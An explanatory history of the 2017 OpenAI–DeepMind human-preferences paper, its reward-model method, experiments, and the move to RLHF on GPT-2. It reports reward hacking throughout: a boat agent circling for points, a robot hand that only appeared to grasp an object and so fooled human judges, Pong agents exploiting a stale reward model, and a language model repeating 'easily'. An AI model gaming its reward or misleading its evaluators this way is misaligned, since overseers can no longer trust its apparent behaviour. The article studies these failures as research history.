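# The 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind human-preferences project and the origins of RLHF at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

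## What were OpenAI and DeepMind trying to do together in 2017?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is a machine-learning paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. It came out of a joint safety project between OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory in San Francisco, and DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory in London now called Google DeepMind. The researchers trained software agents to play video games and move simulated robots without showing them a score. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent and picked the better one, and the agent learned from those choices.

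Methods of this kind are now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They use human judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer, and then train an AI system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used RLHF to turn language models into the assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The basic method has changed little. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to make RLHF at Google DeepMind need less data, but they still fitted a reward model to people's choices and used its signals to update a language model.

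### A robot that cleans a table

Christiano and his co-authors introduced their problem with the example of a robot learning to clean a table by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The robot tries some movements, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the movements that bring higher rewards. The part of the system that chooses the movements is called the policy. The reward function calculates the reward, and in ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer writes this function in advance.

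An engineer can use the score as the reward in a video game, but cleaning a table has no score, so the reward function has to rely on what the robot's sensors register. The engineer might give the robot one point for every second in which its camera shows no crumbs. The robot could then earn points by wiping the table, but also by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor or pointing the camera at the wall. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the reward but fails to do what its designers wanted.

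One way to avoid writing the rule is for a person to clean the table while the robot records it. The robot can then copy the movements or infer the person's goal from them. Christiano and colleagues objected that this fails when people cannot demonstrate the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and a body very different from ours. Another way is for a person to score everything the robot does, but this would take too much human time because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They estimated that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before people could train a modern system on it.

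The reward model reduces the human time needed. A person judges a small sample of the robot's behaviour, the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the robot practises using the predictions as its reward. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that worked for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, that non-experts could use, that scaled to large problems, and that needed little human time. They did not mention safety in these aims, which any company selling robots could have shared.

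Two more terms, pretraining and post-training, come from language models, which entered the story later. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. A comparable robot would have watched years of kitchen video. It could predict how a person wipes a table and equally well how a toddler spills soup on one, and nothing in its training would favour wiping over spilling. Post-training is all the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, and RLHF is one technique within it. The agents of 2017 had no pretraining to build on and began by moving at random.

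### Why a hand-written reward looked dangerous

A year before the joint paper, two of its six authors, Amodei and Christiano, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It listed research problems related to accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané then worked at Google Brain, a Google research group separate from DeepMind. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them remembered it as the first mainstream paper on AI safety. That is a friend's memory, but the co-authors did want the paper to be mainstream. They thought that discussing extreme scenarios with superintelligent machines led to needless speculation, and they preferred to describe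 an office-cleaning robot.

If a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make more messes. If a designer notices that robots that clean well use a lot of bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot might pour bleach down the drain. Rewarding bleach use is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

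Amodei and colleagues argued that bad rewards like these have general causes, which a more skilled engineer could not remove. A robot perceives only part of its surroundings, so its designer has to reward it for how things appear. A more complex agent also has more strategies available, which makes it more likely that one of them exploits a flaw in the reward. They conceded that designers could usually find and fix such flaws in the simple systems of 2016. Their safety argument therefore rested on a forecast about later systems, which would act for longer and under more complicated rewards. They also noted that most existing work on the problem was theoretical.

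OpenAI soon had its own example, which Jack Clark and Amodei described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent steered into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players. The mistake did no harm, and a better choice of benchmark would have avoided it, but specialists had made it in a simple game and discovered it only by watching the result. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

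*Concrete Problems* also contains something close to a plan for the 2017 project, in its discussion of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot judge well unaided. In 2016, the paper described the difficulty mainly as one of time and effort. The best measure of a cleaning robot's work might be how happy the office's owner would be after inspecting the room for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designer relies on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which invite reward hacking. *Concrete Problems* proposed that an agent see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but still have to do well on all of them. The agent could train a model to predict the reward on the other attempts, and ask for a judgement where it would learn the most from one.

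They also suggested an order for the experiments: start with balancing a pole, giving the reward on a random tenth of attempts, then move on to Atari games, and then try something like robot locomotion with a person supplying the rewards. The 2017 team tested its method with human judges on simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and Atari games. The main difference was that the judges compared clips instead of giving scores.

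*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that learning the reward function would not eliminate reward hacking, because a learned function can assign abnormally high values to some unusual situations and an agent may find them. The 2017 team encountered reward hacking when people stopped giving feedback early in training.

### Christiano's case for expensive judgements

A footnote in *Concrete Problems* traces much of this plan to an informal essay by one of its authors on a blog about "AI control". The blog was Christiano's, and it had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, according to the LessWrong page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Christiano dates his first post on learning from human evaluations to 2015.

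Christiano had developed much of the idea before any experiment, as shown by *Efficient feedback*, his undated essay on the website Arbital. His example is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, which is closer to ChatGPT than to Atari games. The program could be trained to copy answers that people have written, but then it would have to answer as a person would, even where it could do better by other means, and it would get no credit for a good answer that differed from the stored one. Alternatively, people could rate the program's own answers, but they would have to keep supplying new ratings because the answers change as the program learns. Christiano proposed training an "evaluator" to predict the ratings and, at the same time, using those predictions to train the program. He also saw a reason to prefer comparisons to scores, because standards should rise as the program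 improves and scores would then need constant readjustment, while comparisons would not.

That is most of the 2017 design, apart from the video clips. Christiano wrote that the idea was in some sense very straightforward and that he expected it to be hard to make work well.

Christiano explained his unusual reasons for working on RLHF much later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to keep AI systems aligned with human wishes was to have people, perhaps with AI help, evaluate what a system does, and to train the system towards what they rate highly. He expected the plain version to run into serious trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well only until nobody could stop it. He was interested in more elaborate methods that might deal with these problems. All of them needed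 a system that could learn from costly human judgements, but according to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought such training impractical. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection.

This is one man's report of his conversations. He published it about two months after ChatGPT came out, in a post defending the work against critics who believed it had hastened dangerous AI, so he had some reason to stress the safety motive and other people's doubts. The older documents support his main point, though they don't show how widespread the pessimism was. *Efficient feedback* treats the expense of human input as the obstacle to experiments on AI control, and the 2017 paper calls direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive".

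### Six authors and a plan to continue

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, as the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) notes, and joined OpenAI full-time that year. By Christiano's account, he first considered using simulated feedback, with a program standing in for the human judge. This would have been cheaper and quicker, and would have shown whether an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. His manager, Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI from Google Brain, persuaded him that going straight to real people would be more convincing. The published paper includes both and compares the human judges against the simulated one. It appeared in June, less than half a year after Christiano started full-time. Christiano does not explain how DeepMind came to join.

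Leike, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team, worked there with Martic and Legg, who had co-founded the company. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI. Sources differ on Brown's affiliation. The first version of the paper lists a private e-mail address and no employer for him, while *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of 12 June, places him at OpenAI. The version that Christiano and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference that December lists him under "Google Brain", with a footnote that he did the work while at OpenAI. The project was therefore a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, and Google Brain's only connection to it was that it later employed Brown.

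In their announcement, Leike and colleagues called the paper the first result of an ongoing collaboration on technical AI safety, and argued that such research should be open so that good practices spread. A day later, in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Alex Ray presented the method as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions. They added that the two organisations planned to keep collaborating on topics that touch on long-term AI safety. They also admitted that, however much feedback people give, the result can only be as good as their judgement. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object had learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

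Neither announcement named a next project or a date, so the promise amounted to a statement of goodwill. In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), a podcast interview, Leike said that the collaboration had just started, that follow-up work was under way, and that he hoped the two labs would work more closely together. The interview came out in March 2018 but was probably recorded some months earlier, because Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, mentioned talking to Amodei "a few months ago", and 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) dates from July.

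Leike called the paper a small step in a direction that few had explored. He ultimately wanted ordinary people to be able to give feedback that would set the objective of a future artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Amodei justified the work differently, saying that the best response to worries about AI was to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today", according to Axios's summary of a Wired report.

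In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic (Fortune, 2023). Anthropic's founders told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that most of their staff had worked together before, and they named *Concrete Problems* as part of that earlier work.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have people, methods and worries in common, but it is unclear which of these similarities come from the 2017 project and which would exist without it. Amodei's website describes him as the co-inventor of RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the project's 2017 paper, claims less. It says that others had already considered the basic approach and that its own contribution was to scale it up. *Concrete Problems*, written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and universities before the collaboration, could also account for some of the resemblance.

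## How did the 2017 method work, and what did it achieve?

Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep reinforcement learning. In earlier work, engineers had often listed the useful features by hand, but in deep reinforcement learning a neural network has to learn them from raw pixels or joint positions, over millions of steps of practice. Most of the team's design choices follow from this change of scale.

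### Three processes at once

The system has two main parts, both neural networks. The policy takes the agent's observations, such as the last four frames of an Atari game or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and outputs an action. The reward model, which the 2017 paper calls a reward predictor, takes an observation (and, for the robots, the action) and outputs a number.

Three processes run side by side:

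1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the left or the right clip, marks a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the first process picks up the updated version.

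These all run at the same time, so the agent keeps practising with an imperfect reward while answers come in. Amodei described the effect to 80,000 Hours using Pong. If the opponent scores in the left clip and the agent scores in the right one, the person picks the right one. As the agent improves, the clips differ more subtly, and the reward model has to learn finer distinctions. The person also sees the results of earlier answers. If the reward model has learned to reward the wrong thing, the agent's odd behaviour appears in the clips, and the person can vote against it.

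The team requested comparisons more often early in training. A quarter of the comparisons for each robot, and the first 500 for each Atari game, came from an untrained policy moving at random. After that, the team requested them steadily less often but never stopped, because the agent kept reaching situations that the reward model had not been trained on. For the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which kept old comparisons from outweighing new ones.

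Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm could have trained the policy. The team chose policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected, because other researchers had used them successfully with rewards that change during training. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which also trains an estimate of future reward to help distinguish good actions from favorable positions. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. They kept the usual settings except for TRPO's bonus for varied actions, which they adjusted because TRPO can stop exploring too soon if the reward is still changing.

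### From a choice to a reward

A comparison records only that somebody liked clip A better than clip B, whereas the policy needs a reward at every step. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose as though each step had a hidden reward: they add up the rewards in each clip and tend to pick the clip with the higher total. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person picks A is

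P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference between the totals counts.

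To allow for mistakes, the team assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which turns 0.73 into 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71. The correction matters more when the reward model strongly favours one clip in a pair, because it keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 0.95. Otherwise the probability could get close to 1, and a single mistaken answer would then count as overwhelming evidence that the model is wrong.

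Training the reward model means making these predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − sum over all comparisons of ( μ(A) × log P(A over B) + μ(B) × log P(B over A) )

Here μ stands for the person's answer. If the person picked A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are 0.5. The team threw away pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, with the correction for mistakes, the loss is 0.35 if the person picks A and 1.23 if the person picks B, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more than an expected one.

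Each correction raises the predicted reward for every step of the chosen clip and lowers it for every step of the rejected one. A single Pong comparison therefore gives a very crude correction, because most of the steps it rewards show only a ball in flight. Balls in flight also appear in rejected clips, so over thousands of comparisons those corrections largely cancel out, while the moments when the ball passes the opponent's paddle keep gaining reward. Judgements about whole clips gradually produce rewards for single steps this way.

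The comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot determine where zero lies. The team therefore rescaled the reward model's output to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the policy used it. This seemingly minor step can be hard to get right. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) described spending a couple of months on failed training runs before tracing the problem to the normalisation of rewards and pixel data, because the reward model's accuracy had looked fine throughout.

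### Do people add up rewards?

The assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards has drawn more criticism than any other part of the formula. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The sum favours the first clip, because the scrape lowers the reward and the coming crash falls outside the clip, but most people would probably prefer the second.

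Knox and his co-authors proposed that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. They collected human comparisons in a simple grid-based game, and regret predicted those choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned under the regret assumption also produced policies that matched people's preferences better. But the assumption requires judges to recognise the best action, which non-experts are less likely to do.

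A NeurIPS reviewer had raised the same doubt about the paper by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The reviewer suspected that people respond to something closer to value, which includes what is likely to happen next, and asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one.

The instructions to the 2017 judges may have reduced the problem. Christiano and colleagues told them to "select the one in which better things happen", to count only what they saw in the clip, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This is close to asking people to add up rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tested whether people can be steered toward a particular way of judging. People trained in one followed it closely, but in a follow-up experiment the effect did not always carry over to a new task. Changing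 only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not others. The 2017 team did not compare different instructions, so the effect of theirs is unknown.

People may not prefer the higher-scoring behavior even when they can see the scores. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, five volunteers compared clips with the true total score displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy.

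None of this has replaced the original formula. Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors say summed reward is still the most common assumption, partly because it is simpler to use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses the 2017 reward model as the standard design for its experiments.

### Which clips to show

The team trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and gave the policy the average of their normalised outputs. Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's errors. The models' predictions also differ most where there is little evidence, so the team used those differences to choose which clips to ask about. A program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each reward model predict the person's choice, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*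 (2017), a blogger's summary of a discussion with him, Amodei saw an advantage in modelling the person's judgments because the system could then request feedback only where it was most uncertain.

Christiano and colleagues called their rule for selecting pairs a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They wrote that the program would ideally estimate how useful each answer would be.

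Later experiments suggest that the choice of questions has a modest effect. In tests on a simulated running robot, *LEMUR* (2026) reports a consistent gain from choosing uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, but the gain was much smaller than the effect of clip length. *SENIOR* (2025) identifies a likely problem with this approach, since people may also be unable to judge the uncertain pairs, for example when the robot barely moves. Its alternative favours clips with plenty of movement in clearly different directions.

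### Robots and Atari games with the score hidden

To measure how well the method worked, the team used tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the agent. In the standard versions of the robot tasks, an attempt can end when the robot falls over. Such endings would have revealed to the agent that falling is bad, so the team removed them. They also covered the score on the Atari screens, and in the driving game Enduro they covered the speedometer too.

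They then trained agents on three sources of reward. Some learned from human comparisons, made mostly by contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Others learned from a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The rest used ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score and served as the benchmark. Comparing the human and simulated judges shows how much performance the agent loses by learning from comparisons at all and how much more it loses because people make mistakes.

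The eight robot tasks ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator and ranged from balancing a pole to making a four-legged "Ant" walk. Each agent learned from either 700 human comparisons or 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective.

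On the Ant task, human feedback clearly beat the simulated judge. The team had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful hint. The true score also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well.

The instructions for other robots were just as specific. For the one-legged Hopper, people were to check first whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tie-breaker. The contractors were therefore applying a written rule close to the hidden score. Their results show that a network can recover such a rule from a few hundred human choices, but are weaker evidence that the method can learn a preference nobody has put into words.

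With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true score, although the comparisons contained no information that the score lacked. Christiano and his co-authors suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which helps an agent early in training. A NeurIPS reviewer, who also thought the method rather incremental, found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues mentioned two other possible causes, the scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions, but they ran no experiment to decide between them.

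The seven Atari games were harder. Each agent learned from 5,500 human comparisons. With the simulated judge, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. Agents on Seaquest and Qbert reached that level more slowly, and those on Space Invaders and Breakout improved a lot but never reached it. On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and 40 per cent fewer simulated comparisons often gave similar results. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human comparisons were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked uneven hours, which bunched their answers around particular stages of training.

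The agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, a puzzle game in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colours of its blocks. The team thought that a clip of a second or two might be too confusing to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system failed to work at all on a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout". That is harsher than the paper's results for Breakout, which were scores of 20, or 50 with enough simulated comparisons.

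In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on the contractors' feedback outperformed the one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm, although DQN, another standard algorithm, did about as well from the score alone. The player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that moves at random hardly ever does, so it rarely gets points to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Ant and Enduro are the best evidence that people can add something a score lacks, which in both cases was guidance on how to get started.

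Every result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. On two of the robot tasks, an author stood in for the contractors because time was short. Single runs make small differences between human and simulated feedback hard to interpret, because luck plays a large part in reinforcement learning. When Rahtz repeated a training run that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, the same settings succeeded only one time in three. Rahtz's reproduction took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in computing, even though the version of the method released with OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* has fewer than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the agents.

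### The backflip and the bill

The method was meant for tasks with no score, though hidden scores were useful for measurement. The best-known example is the backflip. One author compared about 900 pairs of clips of the Hopper robot in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again. Over the same period, it got about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI. Amodei, Christiano and Ray also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the result was much less elegant.

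The team taught two more behaviours this way. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

These demonstrations have no control group and no measure of success beyond the videos. They also don't show that ordinary users could teach new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues state that they gave the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves, although Leike and colleagues cited the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach in as little as 30 minutes. The contractors worked only on tasks that already had a score.

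The saving in human time is better established. In an Atari run, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the agent's play. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair. Christiano and his co-authors estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. They concluded that cutting human feedback further would bring diminishing returns.

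DeepMind took a different view in its announcement, saying that the method still needed too many comparisons to suit real problems. The two views probably differ because they concern different kinds of task. The $36 estimate is based on judgements that take about four seconds each and need no expertise. If each judgement took five minutes, 5,000 of them would take more than 400 hours.

### Taking the method apart

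Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed one component at a time to see which mattered. They used the simulated judge for all these tests, with 700 comparisons per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game.

In tests on the robots, clips worked much better than single frames. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

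The team also tried replacing comparisons with exact scores for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the network had trouble predicting it. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. The team used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. This test couldn't measure that advantage because its simulated judge was perfectly consistent at both.

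In the most important test, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of spreading them throughout, and the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements. The reward model had received 5,000 comparisons, so quantity was not the problem. But an untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many lost balls and few winning shots.

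Leike explained the general mechanism to Wiblin and Harris. As the agent learns, it reaches situations unlike those in the comparisons. The reward model cannot detect that these situations are unfamiliar, because neural networks tend to give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs, and some of the rewards it predicts are too high. The agent then learns whatever behaviour earns the mistaken reward. Leike said the team had not tried adding a detector for unfamiliar situations. Instead, they kept asking for human comparisons, which lets a person see the strange behaviour and rate it lower.

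Continued feedback protects the agent in training, but it does not guarantee a sound reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents with a method close to the 2017 one, then froze the finished reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. On Half-Cheetah, more training between rounds of comparisons made the original agents better but the new ones worse. The researchers suspected that nearly all the comparisons then showed skilled behaviour, leaving the reward model with little data for scoring an untrained agent. An earlier joint follow-up by the two labs, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), had reported reward hacking.

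In a small simulated world of two rooms, McKinney and his co-authors found that averaging five reward models made little difference to the original agents but prevented the failures in the new ones. This suggests the 2017 ensemble may have had a benefit its designers did not test for. It also means that the success of the 2017 agents shows less about their reward models than it seems to, because a reward model that a person keeps correcting can guide one agent well without having captured the task.

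### What the judges could not see

The Pong agents exploited a reward model that no longer matched human judgments, whereas the robot hand fooled the human judges themselves by only appearing to grasp an object. Even a reward model that predicted people's approval perfectly would have rewarded this trick, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced it. According to OpenAI, the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. They could do so because they knew what a real grasp was and could see that the hand wasn't grasping the object.

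The 2017 experiments included no language tasks, and the agents only pressed buttons and moved joints. Leike and colleagues listed feedback in ordinary language as something to explore later. Amodei did have language tasks in mind, and the examples he gave 80,000 Hours were holding a conversation and acting as a personal assistant that arranges someone's life without passing private information to their boss.

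Because the agents were not pretrained, they also had no earlier abilities for the training to damage. The team therefore had no use for a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting version and became important once OpenAI applied the method to language. The project left open whether a few thousand comparisons could redirect a network that had already learned a great deal.

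The 2017 project also did not test the method on work that the judge could not evaluate. Contractors could learn each Atari game in five minutes and compare clips in seconds, and events after a clip ended did not count. Qbert was the closest to a task that people found hard to judge. The method failed on it with human feedback, although with the simulated judge it eventually did almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

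## How did OpenAI take the method from video games to ChatGPT?

After the 2017 paper, Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models immediately. He hoped to finish a first version by mid-2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification by the end of that year. In iterated amplification, people supervise difficult work with the help of AI systems. He later said both timetables were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

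### A weak prototype and a reason to scale

In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later built OpenAI's first GPT language model, helped Christiano try the idea on LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. Transformers, the networks behind all the GPT models, had not come out yet. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the same time, was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right domain. He wanted to begin with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. Debate and amplification both require the person and the system to exchange ideas in words, so neither can work with an agent that only presses buttons. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. The team first had to build a lot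 of infrastructure, because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

Amodei, who had started OpenAI's safety team, also saw the weakness of early language models as a problem. When Anthropic's founders discussed GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 in the filmed conversation, he said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models were not smart enough for it. He had given a similar reason in 2019, when he told a journalist that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values.

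"The whole reason" is probably too strong. Another founder immediately added that the safety team had worked on scaling because forecasting AI trends would help the team be taken seriously, and Amodei agreed. He was also speaking as head of a company that justifies building large models partly by their value for safety research. Still, the failed LSTM prototype fits his account.

### Starting from GPT-2

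Irving's team published its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Five of the eight authors, including Amodei and Brown, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper the following year, so the work on feedback and scaling shared researchers as well as a rationale.

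The team chose four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read the passage and picked the best of four candidate texts. Offering four instead of two made better use of the time they spent reading.

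An earlier version had asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. Christiano had predicted this drift in *Efficient feedback*, his early essay on the method.

The reward model had to interpret text, so the team built it from the same pretrained network as the policy and replaced the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They extended the 2017 formula for the labeller's choice to four options. The predicted chance of picking a text is exp(r) for that text divided by the sum of exp(r) for all four. The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. Like the TRPO algorithm used for the simulated robots, PPO keeps each update small.

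### The KL penalty

GPT-2 already wrote fluent English, but reinforcement learning could easily ruin its writing. The team demonstrated this with a simulated judge, a program that scored how positive a text sounded. When trained on that score alone, the model produced strings of words like "easily easily easily!", which the program rated highly.

To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward:

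R = r − β × log(π / π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the current policy writes that text, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model would write it. The number β scales the penalty.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 2, β is 0.1, and the log ratio is 5, which means the policy is now about 148 times as likely to write this answer as the starting model was. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the policy receives a reward of 1.5. An answer with a score of only 1.8 but a log ratio of 1 would receive a reward of 1.7, so training would favour it over the first.

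A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small changes in the probability of each token can therefore change the probability of the whole answer by a factor of 148. If the policy makes every token in a 50-token answer 10 per cent more likely, the log ratio is already 4.8.

The log ratio, averaged over the texts that the policy writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The "KL penalty" is named after it. Ziegler and colleagues also derived the policy that maximises the penalised reward. It gives each text a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), which shifts the starting model's probabilities towards texts with high scores. With β at 0.1, which the team used for news summaries, a score advantage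 of 0.1 multiplies a text's odds by 2.7, and an advantage of a full point multiplies them by about 22,000. The starting model's probabilities therefore largely determine the choice between texts with nearly equal scores but have little effect when the scores are far apart.

The penalty kept the policy writing the kind of text that the reward model could score reliably, and it stopped the policy from settling on one stock answer. In the style tasks, where labellers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

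The KL penalty came from outside the OpenAI–DeepMind project. Ziegler and his co-authors credited it to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 to fine-tune neural networks with rewards based on music theory, and in 2019 to train dialogue systems on implicit human preferences. *Sequence Tutor*, the earlier of their two papers, has no authors in common with the 2017 preferences paper.

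### Happy endings and copied sentences

On the style tasks, people preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 labels to those of the starting model 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for vividness. Using 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement. People also preferred the happy continuations 77 per cent of the time to those of a model trained on the program's positivity score. A few thousand human choices, about as many as an Atari agent had needed, were enough to change the style of a large pretrained network.

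The results for summarising were worse. After training on 60,000 labels, the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles. It chose what to copy and usually skipped greetings such as "hi" or "hello", but so did GPT-2 before any training on feedback.

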